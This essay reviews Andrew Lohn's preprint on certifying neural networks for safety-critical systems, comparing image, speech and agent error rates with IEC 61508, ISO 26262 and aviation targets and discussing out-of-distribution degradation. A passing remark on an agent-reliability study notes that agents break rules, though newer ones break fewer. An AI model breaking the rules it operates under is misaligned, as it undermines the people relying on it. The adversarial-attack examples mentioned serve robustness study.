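# Estimating the Brittleness of AI: Andrew Lohn's argument for safety integrity levels and out-of-distribution testing

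## What the paper claims, and how safety integrity levels work

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* is a preprint by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University about what it would take to certify artificial intelligence for cars, aircraft, weapons and other systems that can kill people when they fail. Before such a system goes into service, someone has to show that it does what it must, a process called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The preprint deals with deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts to fit examples. Lohn claims that, on inputs like the training examples, well-known networks for recognising images and speech fail orders of magnitude more often than certifiers normally allow in critical systems. He also claims that their performance falls off only gradually as inputs become less like those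 examples. Lohn therefore recommends that engineers design systems that stay safe when an AI part fails, and that they measure and improve how AI performs on unfamiliar inputs.

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same population of cases as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs in kind. For a network trained on clear daytime photographs, another such photograph is in-distribution and a photograph of a snowstorm is OOD. Being OOD is a matter of degree, and a photograph of a light drizzle is closer to the training data than one of a blizzard.

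Lohn questions the common complaint that AI is brittle. Lohn defines a brittle system as one that works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argues that deep networks may not fit either half of this definition. They fail the first half because they do not work well enough even within the bounds.

Lohn cites *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), by the engineer M. L. Cummings, for the complaint that AI is brittle. Cummings calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside "a narrow set of assumptions", and most of the examples are everyday ones. A speech system understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Snow covers part of a lane marking, and the edges no longer match the car's internal model. A branch hides part of a traffic sign, and the vision algorithm cannot recognize the sign, although any human could still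 read it. Engineers tend to respond to each such case by collecting more training data, but Cummings doubts that they can keep fixing failures this way.

Cummings also describes two attacks. Four black and white stickers made a vision algorithm mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and changing a single pixel made another mislabel an object. Lohn treats attacks as partly separate from certification, arguing that any car enthusiast can drain a car's brake fluid and nobody calls cars brittle for that. This argument applies to the stickers but not to the snow or the branch, where the two disagree about how suddenly recognition fails. Cummings says a small change can make recognition disappear, while Lohn cites an experiment with degraded photographs in which accuracy declined gradually. They could both be right, because accuracy over a thousand photographs can fall gradually even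 if each photograph flips from right to wrong at a single step. A certifier who wants a failure rate needs the accuracy over all thousand. The two hardly differ on what to do next, since Cummings also asks for clear criteria and tests on edge cases.

Lohn posted the preprint in September 2020 and has not revised it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, had recommended a planning grant of $30,751 to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, for Lohn's exploratory research on AI assurance methods. The grant dates from 2020, probably January, since it appears between two entries labelled with that month in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. Open Philanthropy also recommended $15,000 to Lohn personally to write a paper on the robustness of machine learning models in safety-critical systems. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*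 lists both grants under 2020 and cites "Lohn (2020)", without a title, as an example of the work it has funded on gaining high assurance in AI systems. The citation very probably refers to this preprint, which closely fits the description of the second grant, although Lohn's acknowledgement thanks the foundation only for its interest in the topic.

### Why a learned system is hard to certify

The designer of ordinary braking software decides in advance how fast and by how much the program will release brake pressure when a wheel starts to lock. A tester can then check the program against each written requirement. The strictest methods also examine the code. Modified condition/decision coverage, for instance, requires the tester to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

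A network that detects pedestrians has no written specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and a designer who could write one would hardly need the network. Even if the developer freezes the weights before the first test, so that the same image always produces the same answer, nobody knows the answer for a given scene until that scene comes up. Code coverage helps little, because the same multiplications run on every image and a few images may exercise nearly all of them. Testers can still sample scenes and count mistakes, but the reliability of that count depends on the sample.

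Lohn holds AI to the standard for software, although he also cites licensing rules for human operators. US aviation rules require pilots to accumulate hours of experience, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes standards for reactor operators' examinations. An AI that drives or flies does an operator's job, so one way around the difficulty might be to test and license it like a person instead of certifying it like a machine. But critical industries already have procedures for adopting new technology, and a neural network reaches them as a component in a product. On liability, Lohn cites legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney's article "Sue My Car Not Me," which approaches accidents involving autonomous vehicles through products liability, the law that covers defective goods.

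Licensing also has a practical weakness when applied to AI. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a good deal about people, and can assume that someone who can merge and park will also recognise a child in a Halloween costume as a child. The examiner couldn't assume this of a neural network, so passing the same test would be much weaker evidence that it can drive safely.

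### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. The four levels come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and SIL 4 is the strictest. A safety function is one job, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high, and the level applies to that job, whatever equipment carries it out. Only dangerous failures count against the level, so a valve that stays shut while the tank bursts would count, but one that opens for no reason and wastes the tank's contents would not.

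Engineers choose the level by working out how much risk the function must remove. Suppose the tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. The function must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per use, which falls in SIL 3.

| Level in IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of failure per use (rare use) |
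|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The per-use column is for functions that a system needs once a year or less, which the standard calls low demand. The hourly column is for functions needed more often. The two differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the number of hours in a year (about 8,766). A function that a plant needs once a year, and that fails once in 10,000 uses, allows one accident in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ an hour. The per-use figures are therefore unsuitable for a function that a system uses many times a second.

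Lohn prints only the upper end of each band, which is enough to judge whether a network is too unreliable for a given level. The lower end is also useful, because IEC 61508 does not let a designer claim better than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, or 10⁻⁵ per use, for any single safety system.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A up to D. Aircraft makers use design assurance levels, which run the other way, from E up to A.

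| Industry | Level | Target per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Cars | ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Cars | ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (a recommendation) |
| Cars | ASIL A | none |
| Aircraft | A (failure would be catastrophic) | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Aircraft | B (hazardous) | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Aircraft | C (major) | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft | D (minor) | below 10⁻³, in common practice |
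| Aircraft | E (no effect on safety) | none |

The car figures cover only random hardware faults. ISO 26262 sets no number for ASIL A, although summaries of the standard often give 10⁻⁶. In aviation, the severity of a failure's consequences determines both the allowed failure rate and the software level. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and the software behind the function involved gets level A.

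US roads see a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 30 to 40 deaths per 100 million hours of driving, while the ASIL D target allows one dangerous hardware failure in the same time. The comparison is loose because a death and a hardware failure are different events, but it suggests how much Lohn asks of AI by grouping it with software rather than with licensed drivers.

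An ASIL comes from three ratings of a possible fault. Severity runs from S0, for no injury, to S3, for injuries that may be fatal. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how much of the time a car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm. If any rating is zero, no ASIL applies. Otherwise, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

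A lane-keeping system might fail and let a car drift out of its lane on a motorway. A crash at that speed can kill (S3), and cars spend much of their time on motorways (E4). If almost every driver would notice the drift and steer back, controllability is C1, the sum is 8, and the function needs ASIL B. In a car without a steering wheel, nobody can correct the drift, so controllability becomes C3 and the function needs ASIL D. These ratings rest on rough judgement, and Lohn later uses them as a model for grading unfamiliar inputs.

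### How a system can be more reliable than its parts

A car can meet a safety target that its camera could not meet alone. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million times. ISO 26262 applies this reasoning by letting a designer split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to ASIL B.

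The first calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that blinds both sensors, such as heavy snow, they will miss together about once in a million times. That is a hundred times the rate in the first calculation.

The failing component can also hand over control. An imaging system that recognises an input as unfamiliar (OOD detection) might yield to lidar, radar or a person. Lohn points out that the system then runs on fewer components until the handover ends, so the frequency of handovers matters. Some systems also have nobody to hand over to. A sleeping passenger cannot take over a car that has no steering wheel, a weapon out of radio contact cannot receive instructions, and some cyber defences may act too fast for a human to step in. These systems need some way to respond to the unfamiliar input without human help, even if the response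 is to continue unchanged.

Designers can also restrict a system to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it should work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Cummings criticizes AI's brittleness but sees a place for imperfect AI in slow driverless shuttles on protected routes. Operators can easily keep a shuttle off the highway, but they can't prevent fog, so a shuttle restricted to clear weather also needs a way to detect fog and stop.

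### Random and systematic failure

Hourly targets were first developed for hardware. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures, such as a component wearing out, by running many components for a long time and counting how many fail. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Software does not wear out, so its failures are all systematic. Duplicating a program does not protect against them the way duplicating a part protects against wear, because both copies contain the same bug.

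IEC 61508 requires two kinds of evidence. Engineers calculate the probability of dangerous failure for hardware. To guard against design faults, they follow prescribed methods of development and checking, which get stricter as the safety integrity level rises. Aviation does much the same for software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for a program at level A and 26 for one at level D, but it does not require developers to confirm by observation that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours.

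Lohn quotes two warnings against going further and giving software a failure rate. The first is in MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, in a passage reproduced by LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools. The standard calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. Software is usually specific to its application, so the methods used to estimate hardware reliability do not transfer. The standard instead grades software by how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has, and sets the amount of checking to match. The second warning, in DO-178C itself, is that developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and safety assessments cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates.

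Both warnings complicate Lohn's first claim, which compares the error rates of neural networks with these tables. The comparison is still usable, though I think the warnings weaken it.

A program with a bug fails whenever it receives certain inputs, and if those inputs arrive at random, the program has a failure rate. An optional annex to IEC 61508 uses this reasoning to count failure-free uses, or hours of failure-free running, as evidence for existing software. Neural networks are easier to assess this way in one respect, because they make mistakes often enough for a tester to count. But the failure rate depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the program. A perception network that rarely errs on summer roads may err far more often in winter, even if its weights haven't changed.

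## Do AI error rates meet certified failure rates?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its standard test, a network picks which of 1,000 kinds of object each photograph shows. Top-1 accuracy is how often its first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right label is among its first five guesses. When Lohn wrote in 2020, the best networks had top-1 accuracies in the upper 80s and top-5 accuracies in the upper 90s. Accuracies of 88% and 98%, for example, would mean error rates of 12% and 2%.

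Lohn places such error rates in SIL 1 if each image counts as one use. The 2% rate fits, but the 12% rate doesn't, because SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten uses. Top-5 accuracy also overstates the reliability of a machine that has to act. It counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right, but a car can't both brake and drive on when its guesses call for different actions.

A camera in a moving vehicle is in constant use, so the hourly targets fit it better. At ten images a second, a network processes 36,000 images an hour. The loosest hourly target in aviation is one failure in 1,000 hours, which is one in 36 million images. To meet it, the error rate per image must stay below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is the 0.99999997 accuracy Lohn calculates. A 2% error rate is about 700,000 times too high, and a 12% error rate is about 4 million times too high.

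Stricter targets lower the allowed error in proportion. The last column below gives the time that would have to pass between images for a network with a 2% error to meet each target.

| Target | Failures per hour | Allowed error per image, at ten a second | Hours between images at 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft level D | 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 |
| IEC 61508 SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,000 |
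| Cars, ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 200,000 |
| Cars, ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 million |
| Aircraft level A | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 20 million |

Lohn writes that the minimum level for continuous use would require more than ten hours between attempts for top-5 and more than 100 for top-1. These figures fit only aviation's limit of 10⁻³ failures per hour. The hourly scale in IEC 61508 starts at 10⁻⁵, which would allow about one image every twelve weeks at the 2% top-5 error rate and one every 16 months at the 12% top-1 rate. Lohn also puts the failure rate for the lowest automotive level three orders of magnitude below aviation's, using a figure for ASIL A that ISO 26262 does not contain. The difference is four orders of magnitude if ASIL B is used instead. These corrections all widen the gap between the networks' error rates and the certified rates, so they don't undermine Lohn's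 conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that two of ImageNet's labels are for desert snakes, the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, that look almost identical to non-experts. A car that confused the two would not put its passengers in danger. Lohn admits that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for such a varied set of objects, and that the networks already label them more accurately than people do. But critical industries have spent a century developing procedures to handle human error, and have nothing comparable for networks.

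### One missed frame is not one failure

A system that observes the same thing many times can tolerate an error in one observation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses this for a device that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "no entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network checks each frame for the sign, and a simple program counts the detections to determine whether to confirm the sign.

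The pilots remain the main safeguard, and the device is a backup in case they are distracted. A faulty warning therefore counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, the same target Lohn uses. Part of this allowance, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per four-hour flight, is for missed signs. Pilots encounter two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, in effect one missed sign in 5,000.

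The network has to find the sign within 85 metres. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 of them while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes twelve frames. The program confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least six of the twelve, so the device misses a sign only when the network misses it in seven frames or more. If the network misses 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability is

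P(sign missed) = Σ (12 choose i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is a quarter of the budget, which runs out only when the network misses 12.4% of frames. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

From the same aviation target, Lohn arrives at an error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per image and Pai at one of 0.1, which is 3.6 million times higher. A factor of 7,200 comes from counting the two signs in a flight instead of the 144,000 images. That factor would be ten times larger if the whole hourly allowance went to missed signs. The remaining factor of 500 comes from the twelve frames.

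The factor of 7,200 is sound, because the network cannot miss a sign in a frame that has none. It can still raise a false alarm there, but Pai leaves false alarms for later work and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic without them. The factor of 500 is much less sound. Twelve frames from 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt on it, so a network that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If all twelve fail together, the device misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

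Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every frame. These signs raise the miss rate per frame by only a tenth of a percentage point, but they alone cause five times as many failures as the budget allows. The formula also looks too generous when failures are more serious. If the failure were hazardous instead of minor, the target would be 10,000 times stricter, yet the formula would still let the network miss the sign in 3% of frames.

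Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on real, correlated sequences. This works only if they test the whole device, because a network could meet the 10% requirement on single frames and still miss one sign in ten. The aircraft's safety therefore depends on Pai's separate requirement that the device miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ signs per taxi operation.

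### Can a network have a failure rate?

Some safety engineers would reject both calculations. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that failure rates suit hardware but not software, whose failures are systematic. The two standards that Lohn quotes take the same position. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and unhelpful because it does not uncover the design faults that cause failures. Khlaaf applies the same argument to machine learning. The techniques Khlaaf rules out include fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures and adds up their probabilities.

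Pai includes the network's misses in a fault tree as an event with a probability, and admits that this departs from normal practice. Pai agrees that the failures of a network with frozen weights are systematic, but derives a failure rate from the mix of inputs. The probability that the network will be wrong on the next image is the sum of the probabilities of all the images it gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the generalization error, and estimate it whenever they test a model on new data.

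*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) uses a statistical argument to reach a similar position. A learning system estimates its parameters from a sample, and a different sample would have produced slightly different parameters, so its errors are partly random. Braband and Schäbe propose counting these errors toward the rate of random failures that IEC 61508 allows.

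Braband and Schäbe's example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. The two groups overlap, so any cutoff will put some objects on the wrong side, with probability α. The system also has to learn the average and spread of each group from a sample, and 2γ allows for the chance that the true values lie outside the estimated bounds. They allot 0.05 of the 0.1 that SIL 1 permits to the hardware and 0.05 to the learned part, which they split into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025. They call the example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the shape of both groups' distributions, which nobody knows for photographs of streets. For real systems, they suggest either using AI only where its mistakes are harmless or having a simpler conventional system check every dangerous decision.

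Khlaaf's objection does little to weaken Lohn's claim that AI error rates are too high to meet certified failure rates. A network that is wrong on 12% of ordinary inputs is unreliable whether its failures are random or systematic. The objection matters far more to someone who wants to certify a network, because a low average error rate could hide one badly lit taxiway where the device misses the same sign on every flight.

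### The number of tests needed

Lohn writes that certification on well-understood inputs may be arduous and expensive but is conceptually simple, and does not estimate the expense. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

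A network would have to label about 110 million images without a mistake to show an error rate below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. A camera taking ten images a second would collect that many in 3,000 hours, but most would be nearly identical to their neighbours and so not independent. A perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set would show only that the error rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁵, a bound about 2,000 times too high.

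The tester also needs the correct label for every image. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed none of the 1,000 kinds of object. Labels with that many errors can't be used to measure an error rate of one in 36 million.

Testing the complete function takes much less effort. Showing that it meets Pai's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss, though they would have to cover different signs, airports and weather. A determined manufacturer could seemingly do this, partly because a missed warning is only a minor failure.

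SIL 4, the strictest level, requires 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, according to Braband and Schäbe. (Their figure for SIL 1, 3 × 10⁶ hours, appears to be a mistake, since a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour requires 3 × 10⁵.) *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a rougher rule: a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. By this rule, testing for aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

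Airliners meet the target anyway because, besides testing them, engineers examine the design and how it was built until they have good reason to believe that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of another 10n. Makers also don't need to show in advance that a whole fleet will be reliable for its lifetime. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure can support a prediction for that year, and experience from that year helps to support a prediction for the next.

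This approach doesn't work for neural networks, at least for now. The prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider networks too opaque for that. It also has to be confidence that the system probably has no faults, but an image classifier makes errors in every test. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the network with simpler systems that can catch its mistakes. They add that in a self-driving car, such a system has to know where the other vehicles are, and finding them usually takes another network.

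### Error rates in 2026

The best of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested had a top-1 error of 8.7% on ImageNet's original labels, compared with roughly 12% for the leading models in 2020. Some of that error comes from faulty labels. On images with a single correct label, where the old and new labels agree, the same model was wrong 3.1% of the time. These images are probably easier than the rest, so 3.1% probably understates the model's overall error rate, but even 3.1% is about a million times Lohn's figure of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. General-purpose models do worse at this task than specialised ones. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 22% of images even with the corrected labels.

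Speech recognition has improved more. Its usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Lohn's example, Deep Speech 2, had a rate of 5.15% on clear recordings of people reading audiobooks and 12.73% on harder ones. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives about 1.2% and 2.2% on the same two tests. On a broader mix that includes meetings and company earnings calls, the best average in March 2026 was higher, at 5.42%, among the 86 systems that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare in *Open ASR Leaderboard*.

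A person speaking 150 words a minute says 9,000 in an hour, so even a 1.2% error rate means more than 100 wrong words an hour. Most would do no harm, but if every one counted as a failure, the system's failure rate would be about 100,000 times the loosest aviation target. For single images and single words, the gap is still five or six orders of magnitude, and better models have narrowed it by less than one order of magnitude since 2020.

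Lohn wrote before the wide use of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent's task is closer to a complete function than classifying an image is, so its failure rate is easier to compare with the per-use targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times.

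Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Many also did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models did, however, judge their own chances of success better and break fewer rules. The number of tasks also limits what such a study could prove, since even a perfect record on 165 tasks would only show that the failure rate is below about 2%, which is SIL 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that leading agents are still unreliable enough to pose risks and to limit their use in many settings.

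Agents fail in both of the ways that Khlaaf distinguishes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research group METR tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete, describes an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

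METR's main measure is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, and it also publishes the length for 80% success. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means failing one task in five, twice what SIL 1 allows. METR does not publish a length for 99% success because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. Even a 99% success rate would only reach the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

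## How performance falls as inputs become unfamiliar

Lohn's second claim is that as inputs move away from the training data, a brittle network's accuracy should hold steady up to some point and then fall sharply. To test this, Lohn took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet and degraded them in ten ways, at ten strengths each. Three of the manipulations were kinds of blur and three were kinds of noise. Two darkened or brightened the whole picture, and two covered part of it with either one large block or many small ones. The mildest settings were just noticeable to a person, and the strongest made the picture hard but still possible to recognise. Lohn ran the degraded images through five networks designed between 2014 and 2016 (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) without retraining them.

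Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though at different rates and in a few cases fairly suddenly. Under Gaussian blur, it fell in nearly a straight line and then levelled off far above the 0.1% that guessing among 1,000 labels would give. When a single growing block covered part of the image, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because Lohn lengthened the block's side in equal steps, which added more area each time. Many small blocks covering about the same total area at each step reduced accuracy more than the single block did for all five networks, which is a concern for driving in snow.

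Related networks did not always lose performance in the same way. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were both robust to darkening and brightening. Inception and Xception, which share a design lineage, were both robust to noise, but changes in brightness greatly reduced Inception's performance, while Xception responded more like ResNet-50. Testers therefore can't use one network's performance curve to predict that of a closely related network.

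How gradual a curve looks depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white) hurt the networks' performance more than they would hurt a person's, so Lohn tested both over a milder range. The salt-and-pepper scale stops at 30% of pixels. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which Lohn cites, used eight levels running up to 95%. Lohn's whole range fits within the first four. On that longer scale, the same decline would look much more abrupt.

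Plotting accuracy can also hide changes that matter to a certifier, who counts failures. A network that met the loosest aviation target while processing ten images a second would be wrong on about 2.8 of every 100 million images. If light drizzle then lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, the curve would hardly move, but the failure rate would rise about 360,000-fold. Lohn's networks made too many errors on clean photographs for their curves to reveal this problem.

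Recognition of any one photograph can still fail all at once, as with Cummings's branch over a traffic sign. Let T be the strength at which a network first mislabels a given photograph. If the network never recovers at higher strengths, its accuracy at strength s is the share of initially recognised photographs that have not yet failed:

A(s) = A(0) × P(T > s)

A gentle slope then means only that T varies widely between photographs. For a car approaching one pedestrian in thickening fog, T for that pedestrian matters, and the average curve does not give it.

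### Comparison with people

Lohn concludes that the decline is "not so starkly different from humans", but did not test humans on the photographs, reasoning that nobody had designed these networks for unfamiliar inputs. Geirhos and colleagues had already compared people with networks, using different distortions. They showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, asked them to pick one of 16 categories, and gave the same task to three networks, including VGG-19. People and the networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, narrowly for low contrast and by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors were also lopsided, with ResNet-152 answering "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise.

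Speech offers Lohn a human baseline. For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), researchers at the Chinese company Baidu tested their recogniser on several collections of recordings and paid online workers to transcribe the same clips. Lohn quotes these word error rates (the last column is a calculation from them):

| Recordings | Machine | Humans | Machine errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text, read aloud (WSJ '92) | 3.10% | 5.03% | 0.6 |
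| Audiobooks, harder set | 12.73% | 12.69% | 1.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% | 1.6 |
| Commonwealth accents | 14.85% | 8.15% | 1.8 |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% | 1.4 |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% | 1.0 |
| Real background noise (CHiME) | 21.59% | 11.84% | 1.8 |
| Simulated background noise (CHiME) | 42.55% | 31.33% | 1.4 |

Lohn acknowledges that the machine seems less robust than people, but calls its decline gradual and comparable in size to theirs. The error rates are comparable, since the machine never makes twice as many errors as the humans. The declines are less comparable, because the machine's error rate rose sevenfold from the clean news recordings to real noise, while the humans' rose a little more than twofold.

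Those two sets of recordings differ in more than noise, and Lohn's table omits a better control, in which the same speakers read the same sentences in quiet surroundings. *Deep Speech 2* reports error rates there of 3.34% for the machine and 3.46% for humans. Real noise multiplied the machine's errors by 6.5 and the humans' by 3.4. (This version of the paper gives the machine's error rate in real noise as 21.79%, which differs slightly from Lohn's figure.) The machine had also been trained with noise, which the researchers added to 40% of the training clips. Its predecessor was clearly brittle, with an error rate that rose from 6.30% in quiet to 67.94% in noise. The newer system had a larger network and more training data, and most of that brittleness was gone.

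The accent results fit Lohn's reading better. From North American to Indian speakers, the error rate rose 4.6-fold for the humans and only 2.9-fold for the machine. But the transcribers were mostly based in the United States, so Indian English may have been as unfamiliar to them as to the machine, and transcribers in Delhi would probably have done much better. Human baselines are generally hard to establish. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong in one set of phone conversations and 11.3% in another. It also found that the 4% human error rate researchers had long quoted came from a "personal communication".

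### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network fail. Lohn treats such examples as a special case of out-of-distribution inputs. They are also the clearest exception to the gradual decline in performance, because a tiny change produces a complete failure.

Lohn sets attacks aside partly because defences against them tend to fail when the attacker changes tactics, whereas "the snow will not change the way it falls". A defence that an attacker could get around might therefore still help in bad weather. In particular, Lohn suggests that smoothing a network's responses, so that small changes in the input have less effect, should improve performance on unfamiliar inputs.

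At least one popular defence, adversarial training, does not carry over in this way. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples to varying degrees. The stronger a network's adversarial training, the worse it performed on randomly degraded images. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

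The argument about snow also fails for some of the systems Lohn wants to certify. Weapons and cyber defences face opponents who adapt, and the legal penalties that deter someone from draining a stranger's brake fluid will not deter an enemy in wartime. For these systems, resisting attack is part of the function a certifier has to check.

### Measurements since 2020

Average accuracy has generally declined gradually when researchers slowly increased an artificial distortion. But this pattern has been a poor guide to which changes are dangerous, and real changes in location or equipment have produced anything from no decline to a very steep one.

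By 2021, the best models had caught up with humans. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models beat people on most sets. The largest gains came from training on more images, up to 940 million instead of the usual one million or so. But most models, even those with quite different designs, tended to make errors on the same images. A second network with a different design may therefore be a poor backup for the first, which weakens the case for using redundancy to reach a safety target.

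Models trained on huge collections of web images have seen plenty of blurred and noisy photographs, so Lohn's manipulations would no longer be OOD for many of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Recent models lost little accuracy on the older distortions, even at high strengths. Their accuracy fell more sharply on the new ones, although the best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of these distortions. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. These results don't show whether accuracy naturally declines gradually, because the researchers chose the distortion strengths to produce a gradual decline.

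Li and colleagues also separated two causes of lower scores that Lohn's experiment mixes together. A degraded picture is unfamiliar, but it also contains less information, which training cannot restore. One large model scored 99.8% on clean pictures in 16 categories and 51.2% on the vertical lines. After the researchers trained it on the new distortions, its score rose to 93.6% on the lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with irrelevant image patches. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from unfamiliarity.

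Training a network on one distortion, such as snow, does not necessarily prepare it for a similar one, such as hail. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained on one distortion beat people on it, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on another kind of noise that looked much the same to people.

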